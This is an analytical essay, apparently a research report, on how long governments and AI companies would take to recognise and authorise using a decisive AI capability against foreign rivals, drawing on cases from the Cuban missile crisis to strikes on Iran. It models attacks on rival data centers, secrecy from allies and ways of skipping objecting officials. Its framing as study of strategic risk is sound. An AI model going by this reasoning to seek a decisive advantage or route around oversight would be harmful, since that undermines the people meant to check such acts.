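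American officials had expected to strike within days. The next evening Obama told his aides that he wanted to ask Congress first, and on 31 August he announced this publicly. The strikes never took place. Obama told Jeffrey Goldberg, in an interview published by The Atlantic in 2016, that Cameron's defeat in the British vote had been a major factor in his decision. He also mentioned the United Nations inspectors still in Syria and his doubt that missiles could eliminate the chemical weapons.

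The British Parliament's vote deprived Obama of political support but not of forces he needed, since American warships were already within range and France was still willing to take part. Obama already had doubts about acting without Congress, and the vote gave him another reason to ask for its approval. An ally can therefore delay an act without controlling anything the attacker physically needs, but only if the leader cares about having allies' support.

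### Notice and silence

Menachem Begin did not warn Washington before Israel bombed Iraq's reactor in 1981. American officials knew how seriously Israel took the threat, but they learned of the raid only afterward.

In 2007 Israel's prime minister, Ehud Olmert, first asked the United States to bomb Syria's reactor, which delayed him by 86 days. After Bush refused, Olmert made it clear that Israel would deal with the reactor itself, but by most accounts he did not disclose the date. Bush wrote in his memoirs that he had not given a green light and that Olmert had not asked for one. As a result, Bush could not be accused of approving the attack, and Olmert did not have to hear another argument for waiting.

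The United States gave most of its allies little or no warning before it attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. *Trump's Iran war frays ties with allies as oil prices surge*, a Wall Street Journal article carried by Mint, reports that longstanding allies learned of the plans only hours beforehand. The German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, heard from Benjamin Netanyahu rather than Donald Trump. The defense ministers of Italy and Estonia had no warning and were in Dubai when flights across the region stopped. When a reporter asked Trump in March why he had not told allies, he answered, "We wanted surprise."

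He could not keep the preparations entirely secret, because he wanted to use foreign bases. The Pentagon needs Britain's approval to launch operations from Diego Garcia, in the Indian Ocean, or from RAF Fairford in England. Britain had not given this approval by 20 February, according to a report in The Times cited by Amin (2026) in *Did UK Block US Plan To Launch Airstrikes On Iran*. Just Security's *The United Kingdom’s Use of Force Against Iran* cites British press reports that the refusal apparently followed advice from the attorney general that Britain could become complicit in an unlawful attack. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates also refused to let the United States use their airspace for offensive operations.

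The attack went ahead eight days after the British refusal became public. No published account suggests that these refusals delayed it. The United States had aircraft carriers and other bases, so the allies could make the attack less convenient but could not stop it.

Britain changed its position once the war had begun and Iran had fired on several countries in the region. In the UK government's *PM statement on Iran* (2026), dated 1 March, Keir Starmer accepted an American request to use British bases to destroy Iranian missiles in storage or at their launchers. By asking for less, the United States got approval within about a day of the first attack. The next day, in *Prime Minister's Oral Statement on Iran* (2026), Starmer told Parliament that Britain had deliberately stayed out of the first strikes and would not join offensive ones. On 20 March his government extended the permission to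 cover missile sites used against ships in the Strait of Hormuz, according to the House of Commons Library's *Lebanon and the end of UN Interim Force in Lebanon’s mandate*. Chatham House's *UK arguments for US operations from its bases blur the line* (2026) doubts that anyone can separate defensive from offensive missions so neatly in a real war.

### Which allied help would an AI attack need?

An attacker who does not care about political support has to wait for an ally only if the ally controls something the attacker needs and cannot quickly replace. For a bombing raid on a distant data center, this could be an airfield or the right to fly over a country. A cyberattack would need neither. It might pass through servers in allied countries, as the American operation against the Islamic State did in 2016, but the attacker could choose not to tell the host governments.

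An ally that hosts American data centers has more leverage. American companies have been building large ones in the United Arab Emirates, for example, and a host government that objected to an attack could cut off the electricity or seize the building. A company that feared this could copy its model to the United States in advance. This would cause delay only if the attack needed more computing power than the company had free there.

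By cutting off chip supplies, allies could stop a plan to hold a lead for several years, but not an attack planned for tonight. A company in Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, using machines that only one company, in the Netherlands, can build. If Taiwan or the Netherlands stopped exports, American developers would struggle to expand, but the chips they already had would keep working.

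Allied intelligence services might know where a rival keeps its backup copies, or have a source inside its laboratory. They cannot take back anything they have already shared, but if the attacker needs to know more, the request may reveal the plan, and the ally can ask how the information will be used before answering.

Some allies would also be targets, because an act meant to stop every rival would have to stop the AI developers in France and Britain. Their governments would be unlikely to consent, and giving them notice would let the developers hide copies of their models. A leader set on such an act would therefore have a strong reason to stay silent. A pivotal process, by contrast, would need the same governments to take part from the beginning. NATO's preparation in 1998 took 123 days, two and a half times as long as a seven-week lead, even though its members were used to working together.

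### The cost of skipping consultation

The United States punished Israel lightly for its surprise raid in 1981. Ronald Reagan suspended deliveries of F-16 fighters for about two months, and the United States joined a unanimous Security Council vote to condemn the raid. The consequences in 2026 were more serious. Iran's threat to ships in the Strait of Hormuz helped push oil above $100 a barrel, and Trump had to demand naval help from governments he had not consulted. Many were reluctant, although Mint also reports that Britain, Romania and Bulgaria were supporting American operations. Allies that depend on the United States for their defense can't withhold help for long, which makes it tempting for the United States not to consult them first.

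How much an attacker would harm itself by surprising its allies with an AI attack would depend on how complete its victory was. If the attack gave it a lasting decisive strategic advantage, its allies' anger would hardly matter to it. If the attack only wrecked rivals' computers once, the attacker would need other countries to withhold chips, inspect data centers and report attempts to rebuild, and it would be asking for their help just after showing what it could do without their agreement. Sir Henry Dale, the president of the Royal Society, had the same worry about the atomic bomb. According to Hymans, Dale thought that using the bomb without first working toward international control would destroy the credibility of any Anglo-American claim to be responsible owners of it.

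Allies who aren't told about a plan also can't check the evidence for it. In 2007 American analysts independently confirmed Israel's evidence about the Syrian reactor. If Israel had been wrong, the 86 days might have prevented an attack on a harmless factory.

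## Why do organizations delay?

Theories of organization help explain why past decisions took as long as they did. Some predict delay, where the order comes later than it could have, and others predict distortion, where the order differs from what the leaders wanted or the facts required. Only delay adds days to the formula, and even a badly distorted decision can be made very quickly.

### The Cuban Missile Crisis

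On 14 October 1962 an American U-2 spy plane photographed Soviet missile sites in Cuba. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, told President John F. Kennedy at about 9 a.m. on 16 October. Kennedy announced a naval blockade at 7 p.m. on 22 October, eight days after the flight and nearly six and a half days after Bundy told him.

The debate changed Kennedy's decision. He and most of his advisers at first wanted an air strike limited to the missile sites. A committee known as the ExCom also considered doing nothing, diplomacy, a secret approach to Fidel Castro, an invasion and a blockade. Robert Kennedy, the attorney general and the president's brother, compared a surprise attack to Pearl Harbor. The Air Force would not promise to destroy more than 90 percent of the missiles. By Thursday evening, about two and a half days after Bundy's news, Kennedy had tentatively chosen the blockade.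 The government spent the next four days preparing it. On Sunday Kennedy asked the Air Force again about a limited strike and got the same answer.

The delay during the Cuban missile crisis was probably worth having. President Kennedy later said that with less time he would probably not have chosen "as prudently as we finally did". Robert Kennedy thought the world might have blown up if any one of six of the 14 people involved had been president. Decades later, American officials learned that Soviet troops in Cuba already had short-range nuclear weapons, which they might have used against an invasion.

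Graham Allison, a political scientist, used the Cuban missile crisis to compare three models of how governments decide. In the rational actor model, a government behaves like one person who weighs the options and picks the best. The blockade fits this model well because it was firmer than a protest, less dangerous than bombing, and left the next move to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. Such a government would delay only while it expected more thought or information to be worth the wait.

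The organizational process model treats a government as a loose collection of organizations that follow routines. Leaders can choose among the routines but can't quickly invent new ones. During the Cuban missile crisis, the ExCom asked for a limited air strike on the missiles. The Air Force started from an existing plan for a massive attack on Cuba and proposed at least 500 sorties, which would also hit airports and storage depots. Its manuals classed the missiles as mobile, which seemed to require heavy bombing. Kennedy rejected the limited strike because of this mistake, which nobody had checked. Officials didn't establish until the second week that moving a missile took six days, and they then added a limited strike to the options.

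Routines had also delayed the discovery of the missiles. A CIA agent saw part of a missile on 12 September, but such reports usually took nine to 12 days to reach Washington. On 4 October officials decided to send a U-2 over western Cuba. The flight took place ten days later, partly because the CIA and the Air Force were arguing about whose pilots should fly it. Routines may have distorted the blockade too. According to memoirs, Kennedy ordered the Navy to move its line closer to Cuba to give Khrushchev more time. Allison inferred from the position of the first ship the Navy boarded that the line had not moved, though he admitted his account was somewhat speculative.

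In the bureaucratic politics model, a decision results from bargaining among officials with different jobs, loyalties and amounts of influence. President Kennedy chose to blockade Cuba rather than bomb it partly because the blockade's supporters included Robert Kennedy, the defense secretary Robert McNamara and the speechwriter Theodore Sorensen, whom he trusted more than he trusted the advocates of bombing. If he had trusted different people, he might have made a different choice on the same evidence. The model predicts that a decision will be delayed when no coalition is strong enough to win, and distorted when the winning coalition has to compromise.

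The models predict different problems for an AI company whose executives wanted to halt rivals' training for a month. Routines could cause delay if the company's engineers had tested only a tool that permanently destroyed data, because they would probably offer that tool, and building a gentler one could take weeks. If the security chief wanted to strike and the general counsel wanted to tell the government, the result would depend on whom the chief executive trusted.

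In *Rethinking Allison's Models*, Bendor and Hammond (1992) accept that comparing explanations was valuable but find the models poorly specified. They argue that the organizational and bureaucratic models overlap, that some of the propositions about organizations are logically wrong, and that the rational actor model is too simple because it neglects uncertainty about what others can do and want. Allison later revised his book on the Cuban Missile Crisis with the historian Philip Zelikow. In *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, Bernstein concludes that the new edition still has some of the old conceptual problems and does not explain the crisis.

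Bendor and Hammond point out that people who share a goal can still have trouble coordinating if each of them sees a different part of the situation. Even if everyone at a laboratory wanted to act, the laboratory would need time to combine what its engineers, lawyers and intelligence contacts knew.

### Clearances and veto players

The political scientists Jeffrey Pressman and Aaron Wildavsky studied a federal program to create jobs in Oakland, California, and counted 70 separate agreements that it needed. If *n* agreements are independent and each has probability *p*, the chance of getting all of them is *pⁿ*, which may be low even if each agreement is very likely.

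| Chance of each agreement | Chance of all 70 | Number of agreements at which the chance of getting all of them falls below half |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 49.5% | 69 |
| 95% | 2.8% | 14 |
| 90% | 0.06% | 7 |

This makes it surprising that any large program succeeds, which *Improbable Implementation* (Alexander 1989) calls a paradox. The main objection is that agreements are rarely independent. An office may approve because others have, or refuse because a competitor approved. If each of 70 agreements has a 99 percent chance, the chance of getting them all could be anywhere from 30 percent, if no two offices ever refused together, to 99 percent, if all the offices always refused together.

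Supporters of a plan can also improve the odds. Alexander credits the researcher Bowen with relaxing the assumption that agreements are independent of each other. Her work covers tactics such as asking again, combining several clearances into one package, starting a bandwagon and scaling down the plan. If each office that refuses gets one more chance to agree, again at 99 percent, the probability of getting all 70 agreements rises from 49.5 to 99.3 percent. Asking again therefore turns most failures into delays. Scaling down the plan avoids the delay but changes the plan itself.

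The arithmetic gives a probability, not a number of days. If each office takes a day, 70 clearances take 70 days in sequence but one day if all the offices work at once. A president ordering a covert action needs far fewer formal approvals than the Oakland program did, so applying the formula with 70 clearances would greatly exaggerate the difficulty.

The assumption that people act independently may fit leaks better than approvals. Suppose 70 employees know about a planned attack, and each independently has a 1 percent chance of telling an outsider. The chance that at least one of them tells is then about 50 percent. Leaders may overcome a refusal by persisting, but they cannot take back a warning once a rival has heard it. Leaders who work this out have a reason to tell fewer people, even if they lose useful advice.

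In *Decision Making in Political Systems*, Tsebelis (1995) considers both the number of veto players, meaning those who can block a change, and what they will accept. Some veto players get their power from a constitution, like a president or a legislative chamber, and others are political parties. In *Veto Players*, he argues that policy becomes harder to change as the number of veto players grows or as their views move further apart.

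Requiring more people to agree can reduce the options an organization has. Suppose 0 means doing nothing to a rival and 10 means destroying all its data centers, and each person accepts an act only if it is closer to their favorite point than doing nothing is. A chief executive who favors 8 would accept anything above 0, a board that favors 3 would accept anything below 6, and a general counsel who favors 2 would accept anything below 4. All three can agree only on acts between 0 and 4. Adding another lawyer who favors 3 wouldn't narrow that range, because the general counsel is already stricter, but adding someone who favors 0 would rule out every act.

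In this example, the compromise could be worse than either extreme. If only an act at 8 would stop the rival, an act at 3 might only provoke retaliation. But fear could widen the range of acts people would agree to, because they compare each option with doing nothing, which looks worse as the rival catches up. The board and the lawyer might then accept an act they had rejected a month earlier.

Tsebelis's theory is better at explaining whether a change can happen than when it will. Its formal categories also leave out people without a vote, like the OpenAI employees who helped reverse Sam Altman's firing in 2023.

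Veto players may also have an advantage. According to *Veto Players and Policy Trade-Offs*, scholars commonly assume that having more veto players makes a government better at keeping its commitments but worse at adapting to change. If so, a state where many people could block an AI attack could more credibly promise not to launch one.

### Attention and accident

Many decisions wait because no senior leader is thinking about them. *A Model of Choice for Public Policy* (Jones and Baumgartner, 2005) argues that governments receive more warnings than their leaders have attention for, so they underreact to most of them. When an issue does get attention, the response can be large and sudden. The theory is called punctuated equilibrium, after this pattern of long inaction followed by abrupt change.

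Jones and other colleagues had earlier looked for the pattern in 15 datasets, including American budgets, election results and stock returns. In all of them, very small and very large changes were more common than in a bell curve, and moderate changes were less common. They attributed this to friction, the obstacles an institution puts between receiving information and acting on it. *Punctuated Equilibrium in Comparative Perspective* (Baumgartner, Breunig and colleagues, 2009) compared the United States, Belgium and Denmark over several decades and found that friction was greater in the later stages of policymaking in each country.

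Applied to AI, this theory predicts that leaders will be slow to recognize a problem after the first warnings but will act quickly after a shock. The Soviet atomic program fits this pattern, since it stayed small until Hiroshima and became an all-out effort two weeks later. The theory also predicts that leaders who have ignored a problem for years may overreact once it frightens them. For example, after an AI system attacked a power grid, ministers might approve strikes on every foreign AI laboratory even if only one was dangerous.

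The evidence for the pattern is much stronger than the evidence for its timing. Yearly budgets can't show whether a cabinet needed three days or three weeks to decide, and the theory doesn't predict which warning an organization will finally heed.

Accidents of timing matter even more in *A Garbage Can Model of Organizational Choice* (Cohen, March and Olsen, 1972). It describes organizations like universities, where people don't know exactly what they want, don't fully understand their own methods, and drift in and out of decisions. Problems, possible solutions and people with time to spare arrive more or less independently. A meeting is the garbage can that collects them, and the result depends on who and what is there at the time.

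A solution may therefore exist before the problem it supposedly solves. In 1962 the Joint Chiefs of Staff already had plans to invade Cuba, and the missiles gave them an occasion to propose an invasion. Similarly, an AI company's security team might have spent months building a tool to get into rivals' networks for legitimate testing. If executives then began to worry about losing their lead, this tool would be the most readily available option, whether or not it suited the problem.

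Under this model, the timing of decisions is erratic. A decision can take a long time as new people attach their own concerns to it, or it can be made quickly because the people who would object are busy. OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022 before two of its directors knew about it. An executive in a hurry could deliberately raise a plan when the lawyer most likely to object is away.

The original evidence for the model was a computer simulation. Talking About Organizations, a podcast on management research, calls the 1972 article exploratory and far from an empirical study. The model describes a kind of confusion that many people recognize from work, but it can't be used to estimate how many days an AI decision would take.

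### How some firms decide quickly

The theories above mostly explain why organizations decide slowly. *Making Fast Strategic Decisions in High-Velocity Environments* (Eisenhardt, 1989) examines how some executives decide quickly. Eisenhardt studied eight American microcomputer firms in 1984 and 1985, when technology and competition were changing fast. Her team interviewed the chief executive and every senior manager at each firm, and traced one or two major decisions from the first deliberate step to the commitment to act. Four firms took 1.5 to 4 months, and the other four took 6 to 18 months.

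Eisenhardt found that executive teams that decided quickly studied more information and more options than slower teams did, contrary to what many scholars had assumed. The fast teams met often to review current information about sales, cash, engineering and competitors. The slower teams relied less on such information, and one spent about six months forecasting technical trends.

The fast teams also tended to consider more alternatives, and to consider them at the same time. One firm, given the pseudonym Zap, needed money and pursued a partnership, a public share offering, bank loans and venture capital all at once. When its preferred partner withdrew, it quickly made a deal with another, and the whole decision took three months. A slower firm, Presidential, explored one product plan for nine months. When the plan collapsed, the executives had no alternative ready and spent another five months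 looking for one.

Chief executives in the fast firms consulted the whole team but relied especially on one or two experienced advisers. Concentrating power at the top did not reliably speed up decisions, since some autocrats were fast and others slow. At one slow firm, Alpha, the chief executive worked alone on a single product idea for almost a year, and then his entire team opposed it. *Politics of Strategic Decision Making in High-Velocity Environments* (Eisenhardt and Bourgeois, 1988), a related study of eight microcomputer firms, found that centralized power encouraged both chief executives and their subordinates to maneuver covertly. A company that removed its board from an AI decision might just move the argument into the executive team.

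These results are a useful correction, but they come from very few firms, and Eisenhardt developed her propositions from the same cases that support them. Well-run firms may be good at both gathering information and deciding, without one causing the other. The firms were also choosing products and partners, which they could do legally and without government approval.

Even the fast firms' quickest decisions took about 46 days, which would use up nearly all of a seven-week lead in AI. An emergency would probably speed up decisions, as the Cuban Missile Crisis did in 1962. Kennedy's committee, like the fast firms, compared several options at once, and it reached a decision in under a week. But unlike them, it did not routinely check current facts. If it had, it might have learned in the first week how hard the missiles were to move.

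### Small secret groups and whole governments

If five people could approve and launch an AI attack themselves, bureaucratic politics and Eisenhardt's study would be the best guides to how long they would take. The group would need few approvals and would not have to wait for public attention. Its speed would depend on whether its members trusted one another, had current information and had kept a second option open. These theories suggest that a group that had already accepted the evidence would take days to a few weeks.

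For a small group, missing information is a greater danger than delay. In February 2026 the group that discussed war with Iran left out the officials who would have to deal with disrupted oil supplies. A group planning an AI attack might leave out the engineer who knew that the test network lacked the rival's latest defenses. It would then order the attack quickly, without learning that the test was flawed.

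In a whole government, clearances, veto players, routines and limited attention matter more. A plan that needed several departments, new laws and foreign partners could take months even if every official acted reasonably. It would also change as each office substituted a method it already knew or removed a part it disliked. The garbage can model fits best between these extremes, in a company that has no procedure for such a decision and no agreement about who should make it.

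A leader can give a decision to fewer people, but this does not guarantee speed. Harry Truman's three-man committee on the hydrogen bomb still took from November 1949 until the end of January 1950 to report.

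## Do centralized states decide faster than pluralistic ones?

The leader of a one-party state can make a decision with fewer people's approval than the leader of a democracy, and has no independent legislature to persuade and no free press to publish a leak. If approvals take up most of the time before an order, one-party states should decide faster than pluralistic ones, where several independent institutions share power. The early nuclear programs seem to fit this pattern. Stalin ordered an all-out effort to build an atomic bomb two weeks after Hiroshima, but Truman took more than four months to approve work on a hydrogen bomb.

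The opposing argument is that centralized rulers get worse information, because officials who fear dismissal or worse have reason to hide bad news. The economist Ronald Wintrobe used the term "dictator's dilemma" for a version of this problem, in which the more people fear a ruler, the less the ruler knows about what they think. One leader can also attend to only a few problems at a time, and a mistake may last as long as the leader defends it. In July 1959 China's defense minister, Peng Dehuai, wrote to Mao Zedong criticizing the Great Leap Forward, a campaign of forced industrialization and collective farming. Mao removed him, and the famine caused by the campaign continued until 1961 and killed tens of millions of people.

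Both arguments could be right, because they concern different terms in the formula. Suppose a centralized state needs 40 days to recognize a decisive capability and 2 days to authorize its use, while a pluralistic state needs 10 days and 20 days. The centralized state authorizes use ten times as fast but gives the order 12 days later, and either state could still make a bad decision.

### Foreign policy crises

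The International Crisis Behavior project has some of the best data for comparing regimes, with records of more than 500 crises since 1918 (Wilkenfeld, Beardsley and James, *A Century of International Crisis Behavior*, 2026). *International Crisis Decisionmaking as a Two-Level Process* (Boyer and Trumbore, 2000) used 895 cases from the project, each of them one state's experience of a crisis, and found that democracies and non-democracies behaved alike in many ways. Boyer and Trumbore attribute this to states reacting to each other's moves, which hides differences between regimes early in a crisis. The differences appeared only over the crisis as a whole.

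The early stage matters most for decision latency because it normally includes the first major order. Boyer and Trumbore's result suggests that regimes respond at similar speeds, but the evidence is indirect because they studied how governments made decisions and how much violence they used, not how many days the decisions took.

The project's data could support a direct test. ICB's 2003 codebook defines variables for each state's type of regime and for the number of days from when its leaders perceived the trigger of a crisis to their major response. It does not give response times by regime, so researchers would have to calculate them from the data files. The sample has since grown from 956 cases to 1,131 in *Version 16* (2025), which runs to 2021.

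Even that calculation would be only a rough guide. The codebook dates a response to the day leaders formulated it, or to the day they carried it out if the first date is unknown, so some intervals include the time taken to carry out the decision. The day of the trigger counts as day one, so Kennedy's response to the missiles in Cuba took three days if a coder used the evening he tentatively chose a blockade, and seven if the coder used the day he announced it.

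Regime type is also a poor measure of how many people decide, because a dictatorship can involve more people in a crisis decision than a democracy does. The codebook separately records whether one to four, five to ten, or more than ten political leaders formulated the response. Comparing groups of different sizes would test the argument about veto players better than comparing regimes.

The data can't measure how slowly leaders recognize a crisis. Brecher and Wilkenfeld (2003), in *International Crisis Behavior Project, 1918–2001*, define a foreign policy crisis as a situation in which a state's top leaders perceive a threat to basic values, limited time to respond and a high probability of fighting. Response time is therefore counted only from when the leaders accept that they have a problem. A dictator who dismissed warnings for six months and then reacted within an hour would appear very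 fast.

### The pandemic

COVID-19 gave nearly every government the same problem within a few months, and some early comparisons found that democracies were slower to respond. José Antonio Cheibub and his colleagues compared when 166 countries reacted and concluded that democracies hesitated because they were reluctant to restrict basic rights. Abiel Sebhatu and his colleagues studied the members of the OECD, mostly rich democracies, and found that the stronger democracies reacted more slowly but were more likely to follow other countries' example.

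A later analysis of 186 countries found almost no difference in speed between liberal democracies and three less democratic kinds of regime. It used the Oxford COVID-19 Government Response Tracker, a daily record of government measures, and timed 11 of them, from school closures to income support. It counted from 30 January 2020, when the World Health Organization declared a global emergency.

They expressed the differences as hazard ratios. A ratio of two would mean that, on any given day, an autocracy that had not yet adopted a measure was twice as likely to do so as a liberal democracy in the same position. Most of the ratios were close to one and not statistically significant. Among the few exceptions, regimes without multiparty elections were quicker to impose strict workplace closures, but all three less democratic types appeared slower to ban public events.

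These studies may disagree partly because the researchers controlled for different factors. In the 186-country analysis, autocracies at first seemed slower to pass economic stimulus packages, but the difference disappeared once the researchers controlled for national income, government effectiveness and other factors. However, if democracy makes governments more effective, controlling for effectiveness can hide part of democracy's effect on speed.

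Countries also had different amounts of warning, which complicates the comparison. A country whose first outbreak came in late March had seen Italy's hospitals fill up and could prepare in a way Italy could not. The 186-country result stayed the same when the researchers counted from each country's first confirmed case, but this does not fully correct for what later countries had learned from earlier ones.

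Democracies may also have kept pace because they suspended some usual procedures. On 9 March 2020, Italy's prime minister locked down the whole country by decree, without waiting for parliament to vote. An AI emergency might prompt similar shortcuts. The reluctance that Cheibub and his colleagues found would matter less, because attacking a foreign data center would not restrict voters' movements.

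A government that gives orders quickly does not necessarily get results quickly. Carl Benedikt Frey and two colleagues compared 111 countries and found that autocracies imposed stricter lockdowns, but at the same level of strictness, democracies were about 20 percent more effective at reducing people's movements.

These comparisons leave out the first delay, which took place in China before the global emergency began. The Associated Press reported in April 2020 that the head of China's health commission had told provincial officials in a confidential teleconference on 14 January that the situation was severe. The government waited six days to warn the public. Wuhan's mayor later said on state television that he could not release information without authorization. Three days after the public warning, the authorities sealed off his city of 11 million people. China was slow to share what its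 officials knew but acted very fast once its leaders had decided.

### China's bomb, Stalin's surprise and the end of zero-COVID

China's leaders decided to build an atomic bomb at a single meeting on 15 January 1955. According to John Lewis and Xue Litai's *China Builds the Bomb*, a physicist and a geologist explained the science to Mao and other senior leaders. Nobody had to persuade a legislature or the public. Five days later China signed an agreement with the Soviet Union to search for uranium together, so negotiations had probably begun before the meeting. Earlier preparation made the final decision look quick, as it did with the American bombing order of 1945.

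How long Mao took to recognize the bomb's importance is harder to determine. In 1946 he publicly called it a paper tiger, but in 1949 his party gave a physicist money to buy nuclear equipment in Europe. The 1955 meeting came more than nine years after Hiroshima and five years after the Communists took power. They were rebuilding the country during those five years, and they decided during a confrontation with the United States over Taiwan. Fear of American weapons probably explains the timing better than China's form of government does.

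China also stuck to its decision. The Soviet Union withdrew its help in 1959 and 1960, and in 1961 Chinese leaders argued about whether a country in famine could afford the project. They continued, and China tested a bomb in October 1964. A centralized state can stick to an expensive plan for a decade, which is an advantage if the plan is sound, but much the same persistence kept the Great Leap Forward going too long.

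In the first half of 1941, Soviet intelligence repeatedly warned Stalin that Germany was preparing to invade. On 17 June an agent in the German air force's headquarters reported that preparations were complete and that an attack could come at any time. Stalin wrote an obscenity on the report and called the source a "disinformer". He approved a partial alert on the night of 21 June, but many units had not received it when Germany attacked on 22 June.

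David Murphy, a former CIA officer, argues in *What Stalin Knew* that Soviet intelligence officials had learned to tell Stalin what he wanted to hear. Ivan Proskurov, a head of military intelligence who was willing to contradict Stalin, lost his post in 1940 and was shot by the secret police in October 1941. His successor, Filipp Golikov, passed on many accurate reports but told Stalin in March 1941 that talk of war that spring was probably British or German disinformation.

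Stalin also had some reason to doubt the warnings. Several of the dates in earlier ones had passed without an attack, Britain plainly wanted him in the war, and Germany had not yet defeated Britain. Democracies can miss warnings too. Japan surprised the United States at Pearl Harbor less than six months later. Roberta Wohlstetter found in her study of that attack that American officials had many of the right clues but lost them among misleading ones. The Soviet failure was different because one man in Moscow could reject the evidence for everyone.

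The Soviet government acted quickly once Germany invaded in 1941. Two days after the attack, it set up a council to evacuate industry, which moved about 1,500 large factories east by the end of November. Few democracies could have ordered that so fast, but the country needed the evacuation partly because Stalin had refused to believe warnings of the attack.

China was slow to abandon zero-COVID, its policy of trying to stop every outbreak with mass testing, quarantine and lockdowns, but did so suddenly in late 2022. The Omicron variant spread too easily for the policy to work without intolerable disruption, as Shanghai's lockdown of about two months showed that spring. Xi Jinping was still defending the policy in October. On 24 November, a fire killed ten people in an apartment block in Urumqi, where many residents had been under lockdown for months, and protests followed in several cities.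 On 7 December, 13 days after the fire, the government dropped most of the restrictions.

The protests may not have been the main reason. Infections had already reached record levels, local governments were short of money, and officials had begun to relax the rules on 11 November. The government had not prepared for the exit. Only about 40 percent of people over 80 had received a booster dose, and hospitals had little time to stock up before winter. The government reported about 60,000 deaths in hospitals over the next five weeks. Researchers at the Fred Hutchinson Cancer Center later estimated 1.87 million excess deaths in two months among people aged 30 and over, with a range of 0.7 to 4.4 million.

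New Zealand had also tried to eliminate the virus. On 4 October 2021, 48 days after the more contagious Delta variant appeared in Auckland, it announced that it would give up this goal. It then reopened in stages as more people were vaccinated. China had a harder problem, with far more people and less effective vaccines, but it also had an extra year and New Zealand's example to learn from. China changed its policy more than eight months after Shanghai's lockdown began, and rushing the change in the final days could not make up for the delay.

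### Who would decide about AI in Beijing?

China does not appear to have published a procedure for deciding whether to use a decisive AI capability. Xi chairs the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, and leads the seven-member Politburo Standing Committee, the Communist Party's highest body. The party created a commission to direct science and technology policy in 2023, and the full Politburo held a study session on AI in April 2025. China's leaders are paying attention to AI, but outsiders don't know how they would handle an urgent choice or how much any of them would dare to disagree with Xi.

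Fewer senior Chinese officers are left who could disagree with Xi. In January 2026 China's defense ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, the most senior general on the military commission, and Liu Zhenli, who ran its joint staff. Together with earlier removals, this left Xi and one other active member on the commission. Two people could approve an attack in minutes, but few people would be left who could safely tell Xi that a new weapon might not work.

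Chinese officials below the top leadership bargain with each other much as officials do elsewhere. *Policy Making in China* (1988), by Kenneth Lieberthal and Michel Oksenberg, describes ministries and provinces negotiating for years over large energy projects. China agreed on rules for generative AI faster. Its internet regulator published a strict draft in April 2023, and 93 days later, after companies and scholars had objected, it issued a milder version jointly with six other agencies. The European Union took more than three years to turn its proposed AI Act into law, although that law covers much more. Routine policies like these show how quickly agencies can agree on a text, but they are weak evidence of how quickly Xi would make a secret decision.

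Private companies build most of China's leading models, but the party can influence them. Many have internal party committees. In 2021 a state-backed investor took a 1 percent stake and one of three board seats in a key subsidiary of ByteDance, TikTok's owner. A 2017 law requires organizations to assist with national intelligence work. If Xi wanted to use a company's model, its executives could hardly refuse, and they would have little chance of winning a court order against the government like the one Anthropic won in March 2026. Company approval would therefore add less time in China than in the United States.

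It is less clear that Beijing would learn of the capability sooner. Since September 2021, software makers in China have had to report security flaws in their products to the industry ministry within 48 hours. That November, an engineer at Alibaba Cloud found a severe flaw in Log4j, a software component used around the world, and told the American foundation that maintains it. The deadline may not have applied, because Log4j was not Alibaba's own product. Even so, the government supervised the company closely, and the ministry still learned of the flaw 15 days after the foundation did, from someone else. It then suspended a partnership with the company for six months.

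Chinese leaders noticed DeepSeek, a lab funded by a hedge fund, much faster. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, attended a meeting with the premier, Li Qiang, on 20 January 2025, the day the company released its R1 model, and met Xi with other executives 28 days later. But R1 was public, and its makers wanted attention. A company that feared losing control of a secret capability might behave differently.

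American decisions about AI have also become more concentrated. Donald Trump's administration restricted sales of Nvidia's H20 chips to China in April 2025 and reversed the decision in July, after Nvidia's chief executive met the president. In August Trump said he had personally bargained with the company over the government's share of the revenue. In December he announced that it could sell a more powerful chip, the H200. Members of both parties in Congress objected to these sales but did not stop them. The decision to attack Iran in February 2026 involved a similarly small group.

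Washington, then, might not need many more approvals than Beijing to launch an urgent attack on a foreign rival. Courts, Congress and the press would have more influence afterwards, if the attack could still be stopped or reversed. They could do little about an attack that succeeded within an hour, but they could expose a failed one and make it harder for a president to try again.

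## How do the delays combine, and can preparation remove them?

Leaders in Washington and Beijing might need similar numbers of approvals for an urgent attack, but how soon they order it also depends on how early the approvals start. The table divides the main historical cases into the formula's three stages. Recognition runs from the first good evidence to the leaders' acceptance of it, and authorization runs from then to the order. "Earlier" means the leaders had accepted the evidence before they took up the choice. Authorization includes deliberate waiting because the records seldom separate the two.

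| Case | Recognition | Authorization | Execution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb, 1945 | 5 days | 4 days after that (about 45 if begun at the test) | 12 days |
| Hydrogen bomb, 1949–50 | Up to 25 days | 130 days | None (development only) |
| Cuban blockade, 1962 | 2 days | 6.5 days | Under 2 days |
| Israel on Iraq's reactor, 1981 | Earlier | 8 months | 2 days |
| NATO over Kosovo, 1998–99 | Earlier | 123 days to the first orders | 1 day after the final order |
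| Israel on Syria's reactor, 2007 | 4 months | 6 months | Under a day |
| Bin Laden raid, 2011 | Most of 8 months | Partly in parallel | 2 days |
| OpenAI's board removes Altman, 2023 | Earlier | At least a year | Under a day |
| Israel on Iran, 2025 | Earlier | 7 months | Unclear |
| United States on Iran, 2025 | Earlier | 5 days | Hours |
| Maduro raid, 2026 | Earlier | 11 days from the legal briefing | About 2 hours |
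| United States on Iran, 2026 | Earlier | 16 days | 10 hours |
| OpenAI shuts down a service, 2026 | 23 days | Same day | Same day |
| OpenAI releases Astra, 2026 | 26 days | 2 days | Same day |

In the cases where the date of the final order is clear, the act followed within two days, except in 1945, when the bomb was not yet usable. Authorization usually took longest. Recognition took longer when the evidence was indirect, as with the compound in Abbottabad, or when a company wanted firm proof before it released a model.

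The first holder of a decisive AI capability could not count on the early recognition seen in many of these cases, because it would also have to accept that an untried weapon worked.

### Three illustrations

The time from readiness to the act is the sum of recognition, the approval work still outstanding at readiness, and execution, or R + max(0, A − p) + E. Decision latency leaves out E. The worked examples below apply the formula to an American act against a foreign rival and are not forecasts.

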